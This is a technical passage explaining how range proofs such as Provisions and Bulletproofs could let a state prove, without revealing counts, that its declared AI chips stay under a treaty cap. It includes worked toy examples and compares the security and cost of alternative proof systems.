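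In Provisions, an exchange publishes a commitment to each customer's balance, and anyone can multiply these to get a commitment to the total it owes. A separate protocol gives a commitment to its reserves, the coins it controls. Dividing one by the other gives a commitment to the difference, which the exchange proves to be zero. An exchange with a surplus commits to the surplus and proves that it lies in a range. Replacing the balances with chip counts, the reserves with the cap and the surplus with the headroom gives almost exactly the proof that a treaty needs. The main difference is that the cap is public, while Provisions also hides the reserves.

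An exchange that has lost coins has the same temptation to cheat, because it can make its debts appear smaller by adding an invented customer with a negative balance. Vitalik Buterin's essay *Having a safe CEX* (2022), which ChainCatcher republished, gives the example of an exchange that owes its customers 1,390 ether but holds only 890, so it adds a fake account with a balance of −500. Provisions blocks this with a range proof for every customer. Dagher and colleagues chose 51 bits, enough for every bitcoin that can ever exist, and calculated that the sum could not overflow as long as the exchange had fewer than 2^205 accounts. They also suggested 32 bits as a more efficient option that would cover accounts up to a billion dollars to the nearest cent. That seems to be a slip, since 2^32 cents is only about 43 million dollars and a billion would take 37 bits.

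An exchange may also invent customers with positive balances. Dagher and colleagues allow this because it can only increase what the exchange appears to owe. A state could likewise declare chips it doesn't have. That would leave it less room under the cap, but it might be worth doing to hide how small its stock is.

An exchange makes the surplus proof only if it has a surplus, so making the proof reveals that a surplus exists. A chip treaty avoids this leak if every state gives a proof for the same range, starting at 0, in every round. A state exactly at its cap then produces a proof that looks like any other state's.

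Another attack in the paper needs no negative numbers. If two customers have the same balance, a dishonest exchange can show both of them the same entry in the list and count the money once. Similarly, two sites with 7,300 chips each could share one commitment, shown to one inspector at the first site and to another at the second. Range proofs do not prevent this. Provisions attaches a sealed identifier to each entry so that the exchange cannot present one entry as belonging to two people. A treaty could print a site code next to each commitment, if the locations are not themselves secret.

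### What the range proofs cost, and later designs

The range proofs made Provisions bulky. The exchange commits to each of the 51 binary digits of a balance separately, and proves that each is 0 or 1. Bünz and colleagues report that for 2 million customers the whole proof took almost 18 GB, of which the range proofs were over 13 GB. They estimated that one aggregated Bulletproof of less than 2 KB could replace all the range proofs. The 62 MB of commitments would then make up nearly all of the proof.

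The saving matters less for a chip treaty. Provisions used about 6,500 bytes of range proof per customer, which would be about 4,000 bytes for a 32-bit range. If a state committed to 1,000 separate counts, one for each chip model at each site, the Provisions method would need only about 4 MB. A treaty could manage without Bulletproofs, though a shorter proof is easier to archive and send.

Later designs mostly deal with large numbers of customers. *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026) compares several of them. Before Provisions, Maxwell and Todd had arranged the balances in a tree in which each branch records the sum of the two below it. A customer checks only the path from her own balance to the top, but she sees some of the neighbouring sums. The customer next to Buterin's fake account therefore sees −500 and rejects it. DAPOL+ hides the sums in commitments,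 so the exchange publishes one short value instead of a list of millions. *Summa*, another solvency system with a sum tree, puts a range check inside each customer's proof, so it catches negative balances only if customers run the check.

Binance, one of the largest exchanges, proves that the balances add up using a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof, which reportedly takes a 32-core machine about a minute for every 700 users. Xiezhi, by Deng and Clark, replaces the general-purpose proof with faster specialised tools, but still proves that each balance is non-negative.

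A tree doesn't seem worth using for a few hundred chip sites. It is useful when no single party wants to check everything, but an inspectorate can check every range proof on a flat list like the one in Provisions.

The weakness that Mohamed and Karame describe is more relevant. An insolvent exchange privately agrees with a customer, Alice, to record her balance as 0. She agrees not to check it, and in return she can withdraw her money before other customers. Zero is within the range, so every proof passes. If Alice changes her mind, she can still complain that the exchange cheated her. They propose requiring the customer's signature for any balance change, so that Alice could not later claim to be a victim.

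Operators could sign their chip counts too, but the remedy would be much weaker, because an operator that signs for 0 chips still has the chips. Alice risks her money when she signs for a balance of 0, because she gives up her evidence that the exchange owes it to her.

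## How a Bulletproof shows that hidden numbers lie in a range

Provisions commits to each binary digit of a balance separately, so a 32-bit range proof in its style takes about 4,000 bytes. Bulletproofs, by Bünz and colleagues, also starts from the binary digits, but the prover puts all of them into one commitment, and the proof is only about 600 bytes. The method is easiest to understand as a live exchange in which the verifier picks random challenges and the prover answers them. The prover can later compute the challenges with a hash function instead, which removes the need for a live verifier.

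The toy group is large enough for a complete example. The state has 39 chips under a cap of 50, so its headroom is d = 11. Its commitment to d, with blinding factor γ = 45, is D = 549. The state wants to prove that d lies between 0 and 15, so the bit length n is 4. Arithmetic in the exponents is modulo 101.

### The headroom as a vector of bits

A vector is a list of numbers. The inner product of two vectors of equal length, written ⟨a, b⟩, is the sum of the products of entries in the same position. For example, ⟨(1, 2), (3, 4)⟩ = 3 + 8 = 11.

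11 is 1 + 2 + 8, so its binary digits, lowest first, are 1, 1, 0, 1. The prover writes them as a vector a_L. Here 2^n stands for the vector (1, 2, 4, 8), so ⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ = 11.

This alone proves little, because the verifier will see only a commitment to a_L and can't tell whether its entries are digits. A state that is 5 chips over its cap could use the vector (−5, 0, 0, 0), whose inner product with (1, 2, 4, 8) is −5. The prover therefore has to show that each entry is 0 or 1. A number a has this property exactly when a × (a − 1) = 0, since modulo a prime a product is zero only if one of the factors is. So the prover makes another vector, a_R, by subtracting 1 from every entry of a_L:

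| Position | Weight | a_L | a_R | a_L × a_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The verifier needs to be sure of the following:

- the bits add up to the headroom, ⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ = d;
- every entry of a_R is the matching entry of a_L minus 1;
- the product of the two entries is 0 in every position.

For four bits this makes nine conditions, and for 32 bits it makes 65.

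Before anything else the prover commits to both vectors at once. This takes a separate base for every entry, g_1 to g_4 for a_L and h_1 to h_4 for a_R, all derived from the public seed. The commitment is the product of every base raised to its entry, times h^α for a random α. With the toy bits it comes to

A = h^α · g_1 · g_2 · g_4 / h_3.

A is a single group element, however long the vectors are. It binds the prover for the same reason a Pedersen commitment does. Anyone who could open A to two different pairs of vectors could also find powers of the bases, with exponents not all zero, that multiply to 1. Finding them is as hard as finding a discrete logarithm.

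### One equation in place of nine

The four products in the last column can add up to 0 even if they aren't all 0. zkSecurity's *bulletproofs range proofs*, a tutorial with code, gives the example of 6, −4 and −2. To check that every product is 0, the verifier therefore sends a random number y after it receives A, and the prover shows that the sum is 0 when the products are weighted by 1, y, y² and y³. The symbol y^n denotes this vector of weights.

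Suppose the state that is 5 over its cap commits to a_L = (3, −4, 0, 0). The entries encode −5 correctly, because 3 − 8 = −5. Then a_R is (2, −5, −1, −1) and the products are 6, 20, 0 and 0. The weighted sum is 6 + 20y, which is 0 modulo 101 only if y is 30. For any vector a cheat chooses, the weighted sum is a polynomial in y of degree at most 3, so at most 3 of the 100 possible challenges can make it 0. In a group with 2^252 members and a range of 32 bits, at most 31 challenges can make it 0.

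The same weights serve to check that the prover computed a_R correctly. With 1^n for the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) and ∘ for multiplication position by position, three equations remain:

⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ = d

⟨a_L − 1^n − a_R, y^n⟩ = 0

⟨a_L, a_R ∘ y^n⟩ = 0

The verifier sends another random number, z, together with y. The prover multiplies the equations by z², z and 1 and adds them up. If any of the three is false, at most two values of z can hide it. The sum is

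z²·⟨a_L, 2^n⟩ + z·⟨a_L − 1^n − a_R, y^n⟩ + ⟨a_L, a_R ∘ y^n⟩ = z²·d.

It is useful to have a_L only on the left of an inner product and a_R only on the right, because the prover can then commit to each side separately. Collecting the terms that contain a_L, and moving what contains neither vector to the other side, gives

⟨a_L, y^n ∘ (a_R + z·1^n) + z²·2^n⟩ − z·⟨1^n, a_R ∘ y^n⟩ = z²·d + z·⟨1^n, y^n⟩.

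Now subtract z·⟨1^n, z·y^n + z²·2^n⟩ from both sides. The two terms on the left merge, and the result is

⟨a_L − z·1^n, y^n ∘ (a_R + z·1^n) + z²·2^n⟩ = z²·d + δ(y, z),

where δ(y, z) = (z − z²)·⟨1^n, y^n⟩ − z³·⟨1^n, 2^n⟩. The verifier can calculate δ itself, since it contains only the challenges.

With y = 3 and z = 2, the weights are (1, 3, 9, 27), which add up to 40, and 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15, so δ = −2 × 40 − 8 × 15 = −200. The left vector is a_L with 2 subtracted from each entry, (−1, −1, −2, −1). The right vector is (6, 14, 25, 86). For example, its third entry is 9 × (−1 + 2) + 4 × 4 = 25. The inner product of the two vectors is −6 − 14 − 50 − 86 = −156, and the other side of the equation is also 4 × 11 − 200 = −156.

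With the cheat's vector (3, −4, 0, 0) and the same challenges, the inner product is −154, but the other side is 4 × (−5) − 200 = −220. The two sides differ by 66, which is 6 + 20 × 3, the weighted sum of the products that should have been 0.

### Hiding the two vectors

If the prover simply sent the left vector, the verifier could add 2 to each entry and read off the bits. So the prover mixes in random noise. At the start, along with A, it sends a commitment S to two vectors of random numbers, s_L and s_R, with its own random factor h^ρ. After receiving y and z, it forms two vectors that depend on a variable X:

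l(X) = a_L − z·1^n + s_L·X

r(X) = y^n ∘ (a_R + z·1^n + s_R·X) + z²·2^n

At X = 0 these are the left and right vectors from above. (The letters r and x, without a subscript, have nothing to do with the blinding factors r_i and the counts x_i.) Their inner product is a quadratic polynomial,

t(X) = ⟨l(X), r(X)⟩ = t_0 + t_1·X + t_2·X².

The state has to prove that t_0 equals z²·d + δ(y, z). It commits to the other two coefficients, t_1 and t_2, by sending the verifier the Pedersen commitments T_1 = g^(t_1) · h^(τ_1) and T_2 = g^(t_2) · h^(τ_2), where τ_1 and τ_2 are random. The verifier picks a random point x only after receiving these commitments, and the state then has to evaluate its polynomials at x.

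In the toy example, let s_L = (4, 9, 1, 6) and s_R = (2, 5, 8, 3). Then t_0 = 46, which is −156 modulo 101, t_1 = 45 and t_2 = 95. With τ_1 = 8 and τ_2 = 21, the commitments are T_1 = 155 and T_2 = 348. The verifier sends x = 3, and the prover replies with

- l = l(3) = (11, 26, 1, 17) and r = r(3) = (12, 59, 39, 26);
- t̂ = t(3) = 26;
- τ_x = τ_2·x² + τ_1·x + z²·γ = 90, which is the blinding factor that belongs to t̂;
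- μ = α + ρ·x, the blinding factor that belongs to l and r.

The verifier first checks that t̂ is the inner product of l and r. It is, since 132 + 1,534 + 39 + 442 = 2,147, which leaves the remainder 26.

Next it checks t̂ against the headroom commitment:

g^t̂ · h^(τ_x) = D^(z²) · g^δ · T_1^x · T_2^(x²).

On the left, 64^26 = 69 and 122^90 = 8, and their product is 552. On the right, the four factors are 549^4 = 195, 64^2 = 454 (because −200 is 2 modulo 101), 155^3 = 537 and 348^9 = 451. Their product also leaves the remainder 552. D appears nowhere else in the verification, so only this check ties the bits to the headroom. If t_0 were wrong, the check could pass only if two different quadratic polynomials agreed at x, and they can agree at no more than two points. The prover had to fix T_1 and T_2 before it knew x, so it could not arrange for x to be one of those points.

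The verifier also has to make sure that l and r come from the vectors inside A and S. This takes a small trick, because r contains the weights 1, y, y² and y³, which the prover did not know when it made A. The verifier puts the weights into the bases instead. It replaces h_3, for example, with h′_3, which is h_3 raised to the power 1/y². With y = 3, h_3 to the power −1 is the same as h′_3 to the power −9. So A is already a commitment to y^n ∘ a_R in the new bases, without anyone having changed it. From A, S and the challenges, the verifier now computes

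P = A · S^x · ∏ g_i^(−z) · ∏ h′_i^(z·y^(i−1) + z²·2^(i−1))

and checks that P equals h^μ · ∏ g_i^(l_i) · ∏ h′_i^(r_i). The sign ∏ means the product over all positions i, and l_i and r_i are here the entries of the vectors l and r.

The reply reveals nothing about the bits, provided the noise is random and the prover never reuses it. The third entry of l is 1, which the prover computed as 0 − 2 + 3 × 1 from the bit 0 and the noise 1. A bit of 1 with the noise 68 would have given the same entry, because 1 − 2 + 3 × 68 = 203, which is 1 modulo 101. Every bit pattern fits the reply equally well. If the prover reused the noise s_L with a different challenge, anyone who saw both replies would have two equations for each position and could solve them for the bits.

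### Halving the vectors

The proof so far is sound and hides the headroom, but it is long because the vectors l and r together hold 64 numbers for a 32-bit range. The noise already hides the bits, so l and r don't need to be secret, and the prover only needs to avoid sending them in full. It does this with the inner-product argument, which proves that it knows two vectors that match a commitment and have a stated inner product, and which halves the vectors' length in every round.

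Once t̂ has arrived, the verifier picks a random exponent w. It then removes the factor h^μ from P and multiplies by u^(w·t̂), where u is one more base. The result commits to l, r and their inner product together. To make up for a false t̂ by hiding an extra power of u in an earlier message, a prover would have needed to know w in advance.

In the following round on the toy vectors, h_1 to h_4 are the rescaled bases, and u stands for the original u raised to the power w.

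1. The prover cuts both vectors in half, l into (11, 26) and (1, 17) and r into (12, 59) and (39, 26). It multiplies crosswise. The first half of l times the second half of r gives 11 × 39 + 26 × 26 = 1,105, or 95. The second half of l times the first half of r gives 12 + 17 × 59 = 1,015, or 5.
2. It sends two commitments to these crossed halves, L = g_3^11 · g_4^26 · h_1^39 · h_2^26 · u^95 and R = g_1^1 · g_2^17 · h_3^12 · h_4^59 · u^5.
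3. The verifier sends a random challenge e, say 2. Its inverse is 51, since 2 × 51 = 102 leaves the remainder 1.
4. The prover folds each vector into one of half the length. The new l is 2 times its first half plus 51 times its second half, or (73, 10). For r the multipliers change places, and the result is (84, 31).
5. Both sides fold the bases to match. The new bases for l are g_1^(1/e) · g_3^e and g_2^(1/e) · g_4^e, and those for r are h_1^e · h_3^(1/e) and h_2^e · h_4^(1/e). They also compute the new commitment P′ = L^(e²) · P · R^(1/e²), with P now standing for the commitment that includes u^t̂.

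P′ is a commitment to (73, 10) and (84, 31) in the new bases, together with their inner product. In P′, the exponent of g_1 is 11 from P plus 1/4 of the 1 from R. Since 1/4 is 76 modulo 101, the exponent is 87. The folded version gives g_1 the same exponent, because 73 × 51 = 3,723, which is 87 modulo 101. The inner product also matches, since 73 × 84 + 10 × 31 is 79 modulo 101, and P′ contains 4 × 95 + 26 + 76 × 5 = 786, which is also 79 modulo 101.

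The prover and verifier then repeat the process with vectors of length 2. If the next challenge is 3, the vectors shrink to the single numbers 54 and 20, which the prover sends. The verifier multiplies them, gets 70 modulo 101, and checks the last commitment against 54, 20 and 70.

A false inner product almost always stays false after folding. The prover must send L and R before it sees e, so the folded inner product can come out right by accident for at most four values of e. The argument therefore holds in a large group, but in the toy group a cheating prover has up to a 4 in 100 chance of success in each round.

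Vectors of length 4 need six items instead of eight. Each doubling of the length adds only two group elements, so vectors with 256 entries each need 18 items instead of 512. Bünz and colleagues cut the communication to a third of what an earlier version of the argument needed. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026), a paper on the systems that bundle blockchain transactions, analyses the same argument as a warm-up for its own construction and finds the argument simpler because the bases need no special structure and one commitment holds both vectors and their inner product.

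### One proof for all the facilities and the headroom

A declaration needs a range proof for each facility's count as well as for the headroom. The state could make six separate proofs for the five facilities and the headroom, but it can also put all the bits into one long vector. In the toy example, with five bits per number, the facilities with 12, 7 and 20 chips and the headroom of 11 become

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0.

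The conditions that every entry is a bit stay as they were, only for a longer vector. What changes is the condition that ties the bits to the commitments, since each block of bits now has to match its own commitment. Each block therefore gets its own power of z. For five facilities and the headroom, the verifier checks that

g^t̂ · h^(τ_x) = g^δ · V_1^(z²) · V_2^(z³) · V_3^(z⁴) · V_4^(z⁵) · V_5^(z⁶) · D^(z⁷) · T_1^x · T_2^(x²).

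The prover puts the same powers into the right vector and into τ_x, and δ gets one extra term for each number.

The commitments need separate powers of z to catch the state that has 25 and 27 chips and invents a third facility with −10. If all the commitments had the same power z², the state could commit to the bits of 25, 17 and 0. The check would pass, because these are all genuine bits and 25, 17 and 0 add up to 42, as do 25, 27 and −10. With separate powers, the two sides differ by 10·z³ − 10·z⁴ in the exponent of g, which is 0 only if z is 1.

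The verifier must use the D it calculated itself in this check, never a value from the state. Suppose the state with 25 and 27 chips leaves out the invented facility. Its real headroom is −2, but it makes a valid range proof for a different commitment, D′, which contains 11. The verifier would accept this proof if it used D′, but the two sides of the check don't match with the D calculated from the published commitments.

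The prover needs γ to calculate τ_x, and γ is the negative of the sum of the facilities' blinding factors. In the example, one state holds all of these factors. Competing operators would not want to share theirs with each other, but Bünz and colleagues describe how several parties can build one proof together without doing so.

### Size and computing time

One aggregated proof for m numbers of n bits each contains 2⌈log2(n·m)⌉ + 4 group elements and 5 scalars, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and a scalar is an integer from 0 to q − 1. Four of the group elements are A, S, T_1 and T_2, and each halving round adds an L and an R. The scalars are τ_x, μ, t̂ and the two numbers left after the last round.

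The halving works smoothly only if the length of the vectors is a power of 2. The five facilities and the headroom make six numbers, so the state pads the list to eight with two dummy entries that contain 0. On an elliptic curve whose points and scalars each take 32 bytes, the sizes are as follows:

| | 5 facilities and headroom | 1,023 facilities and headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers after padding | 8 | 1,024 |
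| Length of each vector at 32 bits | 256 | 32,768 |
| Halving rounds | 8 | 15 |
| Group elements and scalars | 20 + 5 | 34 + 5 |
| Aggregated proof | 800 bytes | 1,248 bytes |
| Separate proofs instead | 3,648 bytes | 622,592 bytes |
| Commitments V_i | 160 bytes | 32,736 bytes |

With 1,023 facilities, the commitments take up 26 times as much space as the proof, so the shorter proofs of the later variants Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs++ would save little of the total.

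The computing time does not shrink in the same way. Both proving and verifying take time proportional to n·m, because the verifier has to raise every base to some power even though it receives only a few numbers. After two rounds in the toy example, the last base for l is

g_1^17 · g_2^52 · g_3^68 · g_4^6,

and each of these exponents is a product of the challenges 2 and 3 or their inverses. The third, for instance, is 2/3 modulo 101. A sensible verifier doesn't fold the bases round by round. It works out the exponents first and then calculates one large product of powers, which is much faster than calculating the powers separately. Still, that product has more than 500 bases for the five facilities and more than 65,000 for the 1,023. The larger proof takes around 128 times as long to make, and up to 128 times as long to check. Since a state declares its chips perhaps a few times a year,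 this hardly matters.

### Replacing the verifier's challenges with hashes

A live exchange convinces only the verifier who takes part in it, because a prover and verifier who agreed on the challenges beforehand could fake the record, as in the Schnorr protocol. A treaty with many members would need either a live exchange with each member or a proof that members can check without one.

The Fiat–Shamir transform produces the second. Wherever the verifier would have sent a random challenge, the prover hashes everything that has gone before and uses the result:

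| Challenge | What the prover hashes |
|---|---|
| y | the statement, A and S |
| z | the same, and y |
| x | all of the above, z, T_1 and T_2 |
| w | all of the above, x, τ_x, μ and t̂ |
| e, in each halving round | everything so far, including that round's L and R |

The statement is everything the proof is about, which here means the cap, the bit length and the commitments V_1 to V_m (and through them D). Bünz and colleagues stress that the hash must include the statement, which an earlier version of their paper left out. The verifier recomputes the hashes and uses the results in its checks. A prover who changes A to suit a particular y gets a different y, because A is an input to the hash that produces y.

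The one new danger is that the prover can now make repeated attempts in private. A cheating prover with the vector (3, −4, 0, 0) passes if y is 30. In a live exchange it would have one chance in 100, and a failed attempt would expose it. With hashing, it can keep choosing a new α, which changes A and therefore y, until y is 30. In the toy group this takes about 100 attempts. In a group of real size, with vectors of 256 entries, a cheat who relied on a lucky y would need something like 2^244 attempts.

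The number of rounds makes this harder to analyse. Suppose a protocol has three rounds, and a cheating prover has a one-in-100 chance of getting through each. Against a live verifier, it would succeed once in a million tries. With hashes, it can repeat the first round until it succeeds, keep that result and move on to the second, so it needs only about 300 attempts. A Bulletproof for 256 bits has 11 rounds of challenges. Ghoshal and Tessaro (2021), in *Tight State-Restoration Soundness in the Algebraic Group Model*, point out that researchers usually analyse only the interactive protocol and hope that its soundness carries over to the hashed version. They studied provers that can go back to an earlier point and try again, and derived concrete bounds for variants of Bulletproofs. Bünz and colleagues cite other 2021 work showing that the transform is secure for protocols with many rounds.

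Somebody could also alter a published proof and pass the result off as new. Ganesh, Orlandi and colleagues noted in *Fiat–Shamir Bulletproofs are Non-Malleable (in the Algebraic Group Model)* (2021) that real systems were already using the hashed version although it had no formal security proof, and that such attacks had not been ruled out. They proved that these attacks fail if an attacker can make new group elements only by multiplying powers of ones it has already seen. Ganesh, Orlandi and colleagues removed that assumption in *Fiat-Shamir Bulletproofs are Non-malleable (in the Random Oracle Model)* (2025).

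This does not prevent copying. If two states have the same cap, one could publish an unchanged copy of the other's commitments and proof as its own, and the proof would pass. The copier couldn't open the commitments for an inspector, but it could gain time. *Armadillo* (2025), a system in which many devices jointly train a machine-learning model, prevents such copying by including the training round's parameters and the device's identity in every hash. A proof is then useless in any other round or from any other device. For a treaty, the hash would include the state's name and the date of the declaration round.

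### What the security theorem claims and assumes

The theorem that Bünz and colleagues prove for the aggregated proof has three parts. The simplest is that an honest prover always passes.

The exchange is also perfectly zero-knowledge if the verifier picks its challenges at random. The proof works like the backwards construction in the Schnorr protocol. Someone who knows the challenges in advance but none of the counts can choose l, r, τ_x and μ at random, then calculate the S and T_1 that make the checks succeed. The resulting record looks exactly like a genuine one, so, as with perfect hiding, unlimited computing power wouldn't help a rival learn more.

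The remaining part concerns soundness. In the Schnorr protocol, two answers to different challenges after the same first message reveal the secret. Similarly, anyone who could restart a successful Bulletproof prover and feed it enough different challenges could calculate every count, bit by bit, along with its blinding factor, so each count would have to lie in the range. The only other possibility is that the calculation yields a relation between the bases, meaning a set of exponents, not all zero, such that raising the bases to them and multiplying the results gives 1. The theorem therefore assumes that nobody can find such a relation, which for randomly chosen bases is equivalent to the discrete logarithm assumption. The theorem would not cover a state that knew a relation, so the bases g_1, h_1 and so on have to come from the public seed, as g and h do.

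For eight 32-bit numbers, "enough different challenges" in the paper's method means 256 values of y, 10 of z and 3 of x, with about 131,000 runs of the inner-product argument for each combination, or about a billion runs in total. Bünz and colleagues note that a cheat's chance of success is proportional to this number divided by the number of possible challenges. A billion is about 2^30, so in a group with 2^252 members the chance is around 1 in 2^222 for each attempt. Attacking the discrete logarithm problem would be much easier, at about 2^126 steps.

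The hashed version also assumes that the hash function behaves like a random function, an assumption called the random oracle model. No real hash function strictly satisfies it, though standard ones have held up well in practice.

Bünz and colleagues warn that someone could make a perfectly hiding commitment now and open it to any number years later, once a quantum computer exists that can break binding. They describe a remedy by Tim Ruffing and Giulio Malavolta, in which the prover also publishes g^(r_i), where r_i is the blinding factor. This fixes the number permanently, but it would also let the quantum computer read the count. If the counts must stay secret for decades, it would probably be better to keep the plain commitments and have inspectors open the ones they choose soon after each declaration.

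## Choosing a range proof

Several kinds of range proof, including Bulletproofs, could show that the headroom and the counts are not negative. A treaty drafter choosing among them would first ask whether rival states can trust the public parameters, since no other advantage makes up for a back door. The drafter would then ask whether the proof works on the commitments that every verifier multiplies together, whether tested software exists, and what a quantum computer could do to the proof's security. Size and speed matter a great deal for blockchains, where thousands of machines store and check every proof, but a treaty drafter can consider them last.

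### Parameters with a secret inside

Some of the shortest proofs need parameters that somebody computed from a secret number. In KZG, a widely used commitment to a polynomial, whoever runs the setup picks a secret s and publishes g, g^s, g^(s²) and so on. A prover can use these to compute the commitment to any polynomial f, which is the single group element g^(f(s)), without knowing s. Suppose s is 7. The polynomials X + 4 and 2X − 3 both equal 11 at 7, so both have the commitment g^11, and a prover who knew s could commit to one and later claim to have committed to the other.

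The range proof BFGW, named after its four designers, puts a number and its successive halves, rounded down, into such a polynomial. For 11 these are 11, 5, 2 and 1. The number lies between 0 and 15 if the last of these four entries is 0 or 1 and each earlier entry minus twice the next is also 0 or 1. The prover combines these conditions into one statement about polynomials, so the proof stays the same size however many bits the range has. *DekartProof* (Boneh, Datta and colleagues, 2025) uses related tools to prove ranges for a list of committed numbers at once, and *Smaller and faster-to-verify DeKART ZK range proofs* describes a version that uses KZG.

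Groth16 is a general-purpose system. The prover writes its claim as a list of multiplications and proves that it knows numbers satisfying all of them. The proof consists of three group elements, which Christ and colleagues say take up 192 bytes. The setup again contains secrets that depend on the list, so a treaty that changed the bit length or the maximum number of facilities would need a new setup.

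Governments could generate the parameters together in a ceremony. Each state mixes in a random number, and the combined secret stays unknown as long as at least one of them deletes its number. A state that deleted its own number therefore doesn't have to trust the others. To get the same assurance, a state that joins the treaty later would have to add its own number, and everyone would then have to switch to the new parameters.

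Bulletproofs and two newer designs, all based on discrete logarithms, have a transparent setup, which avoids the ceremony. *SwiftRange* (Wang, Chau and Liu) is designed to verify faster than Bulletproofs at a similar proof size. *VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025) reports the fastest verification and the lowest fees on Ethereum among proofs of this kind.

### Proofs that work on the headroom commitment

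The verifier computes D by multiplying Pedersen commitments, so the most convenient proof is one the state can make directly about D.

The oldest method does this with one small proof for each binary digit. The prover commits to every digit separately, choosing the blinding factors so that the commitments multiply to D. A commitment to the digit with weight 8 contains either 0 or 8, so either the commitment itself or the commitment divided by g^8 is a power of h. The prover knows the exponent for only one of the two. It runs the Schnorr protocol honestly for that one and fabricates a record for the other by choosing the challenge and the answer first. The verifier picks only the sum of the two challenges and can't tell which record is fabricated. This is a simple ring signature. The cryptocurrency Monero, which hides payment amounts, originally used a variant of it for its range proofs.

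Bulletproofs replaces the separate digit commitments with one commitment to all of them. The prover first hides its vectors with noise, then runs a halving argument that hides nothing by itself. Its successor, *Bulletproofs+* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2022), builds the noise into the halving argument, which saves three elements, or 96 bytes, regardless of the number of facilities. The proof for the five facilities and the headroom shrinks from 800 bytes to 704.

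Bulletproofs++ uses larger digits. In base 16, the headroom of 14,250 has the digits 3, 7, 10 and 10, and a 32-bit number needs 8 digits instead of 32. To show that every digit is between 0 and 15, the prover states how often each of those 16 values occurs. For a random X, the sum of 1/(X + digit) over all the digits must equal the sum of 1/(X + value) over the 16 values, with each term multiplied by the number of times its value occurs. A false digit such as 20 would add a term with no match on the other side.

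Range proofs can use sums of squares instead of digits. If d is a whole number and not negative, 4d + 1 is always the sum of three squares. For the headroom of 14,250, 4d + 1 is 57,001, which is 237² + 24² + 16². If d is negative, so is 4d + 1, and no squares add up to it. Modulo q, however, a negative number can equal a sum of squares. In the toy group, a headroom of −5 gives −19, which is the same as 82, or 9² + 1² + 0². The prover therefore also has to show that the numbers it squared are small.

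Two designs, CKLR and its improved version Sharp, do this on ordinary Pedersen commitments. They use an exchange like the Schnorr protocol, in which the verifier checks that the answers are small. Dividing the difference between two answers by the difference between their challenges again reveals the secret, but the result may not be a whole number. The proof therefore guarantees only that the hidden number is a fraction in the right range, a property called relaxed soundness. The challenges are also small, which makes a cheating prover more likely to guess one correctly, so provers have to repeat the exchange or use a much larger group.

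Wang and colleagues consider fractions an obstacle for confidential payments, and a chip cap has the same problem. Suppose the toy state, with 25 and 27 chips under a cap of 50, invents two more facilities, one with 1/2 of a chip and one with 19/3. Both fractions lie between 0 and 31. Modulo 101, 1/2 is 51 and 19/3 is 40, and they add up to 91, which is −10. The total therefore appears to be 42, which is 8 under the cap, and the state has hidden its excess without using a negative count. In a group with 2^252 members, two small fractions would not be enough, but about six invented sites would suffice if the proof accepted denominators of around 2^40.

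Versions of Sharp in other groups reduce the problem, but RSA groups need a trusted setup, and class groups need elements of about 3,392 bits to match the security of a 256-bit elliptic curve.

A general-purpose proof doesn't need the product rule. The facilities can publish hashes of their counts and blinding factors, and one proof can show that the counts inside the hashes are not negative and add up to no more than K. Fabi and Leloup (2026), in *Verifiable Settlement and Pricing for Local Energy Markets*, built a similar system for households that trade electricity. Each household's position is hidden in a hash commitment, the operator publishes the community's total supply and demand, and a proof shows that the positions produce those totals. A proof for eight households takes 2.4 seconds to make. But the operator knows every position, and a declaring state that used this method would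 likewise need to know every count and blinding factor, whereas anyone can compute D without knowing any of them.

General-purpose proofs can also be combined with Pedersen commitments or homomorphic encryption, but the system must then ensure that the proof is about the same number that was committed or encrypted. *zk-DEAP* (Ramanan, Haldeman and Apthorpe, 2026) describes how a participant could otherwise attach a valid proof that 34 lies between 0 and 255 to an encryption of 100,000, and the false value would be added to the total undetected. The paper's protocol includes an extra proof that the two numbers match. A Bulletproof on a Pedersen commitment doesn't need one, because the verifier uses the commitment itself in the check.

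HashWires relies on an honest issuer. To certify that a site has 7 chips, the issuer hashes a random seed 7 times and signs the result. To show that it has at least 5 chips, the site reveals the value after the second hash, and the verifier hashes that 5 more times and compares the result with the signed value. HashWires splits large numbers into digits to keep the chains short. The proofs are quick, but they are reliable only if the issuer hashed the seed the right number of times. No one can combine two chains into a chain for the sum, so the method could enforce a limit on a single site but not the cap on the total.

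### Software that others have tested

Bulletproofs has a long record of use. Chung and colleagues list independent implementations in Java, C, C++, Rust, Go and Haskell, so two states could check the same declaration with programs that share no code. Monero adopted Bulletproofs in 2018, which cut a payment with two outputs from 13 kB to 2.5 kB. A flaw in the range proof would let a thief create money, so many people have had a strong reason to look for one.

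Newer proofs deserve more caution. In *Bulletproofs+ in Monero*, Noether presented working code for Bulletproofs+ with tests but asked for an outside audit before anyone deployed it. *DeKART*, a blog post on work by the DekartProof group, repairs an earlier version of the group's scheme that was not zero-knowledge. In a treaty, a proof with that defect could leak a state's chip counts, and the state could not make them secret again.

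Mature components can fail when reused outside the system they were written for. zkSecurity's *Solana Confidential Transfers*, an audit of hidden payments on Solana, warns that the Bulletproofs functions there are insecure on their own, because Solana divides the checks among several components. Engineers who copied only those functions into treaty software would miss some of the checks. The code around a proof can also be much longer than expected. zkSecurity's *aptos confidential assets*, which examined a similar payment system on the Aptos blockchain, covered about 5,200 lines, and the part that calls the range proof was only one file among several.

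### What a quantum computer could forge or read

A large enough quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm to find the discrete logarithm a for which h = g^a, and so open a Pedersen commitment to any number. One such calculation would be enough for every commitment that uses the same bases. The computer still could not recover old counts from the commitments, because their hiding is perfect.

The owner of such a machine could also forge Bulletproofs, whose soundness rests on the same assumption. Inspections would be less useful too, because the state could let inspectors count the chips at a site and then open that site's commitment to whatever number they found.

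An ElGamal commitment reverses this trade-off. Each facility publishes W_i = g^(r_i) next to V_i, as Ruffing and Malavolta proposed for confidential payments. W_i fixes r_i, so the facility can open the pair in only one way, no matter how much computing power it has. The pairs are still homomorphic, because multiplying them component by component gives a pair for the total.

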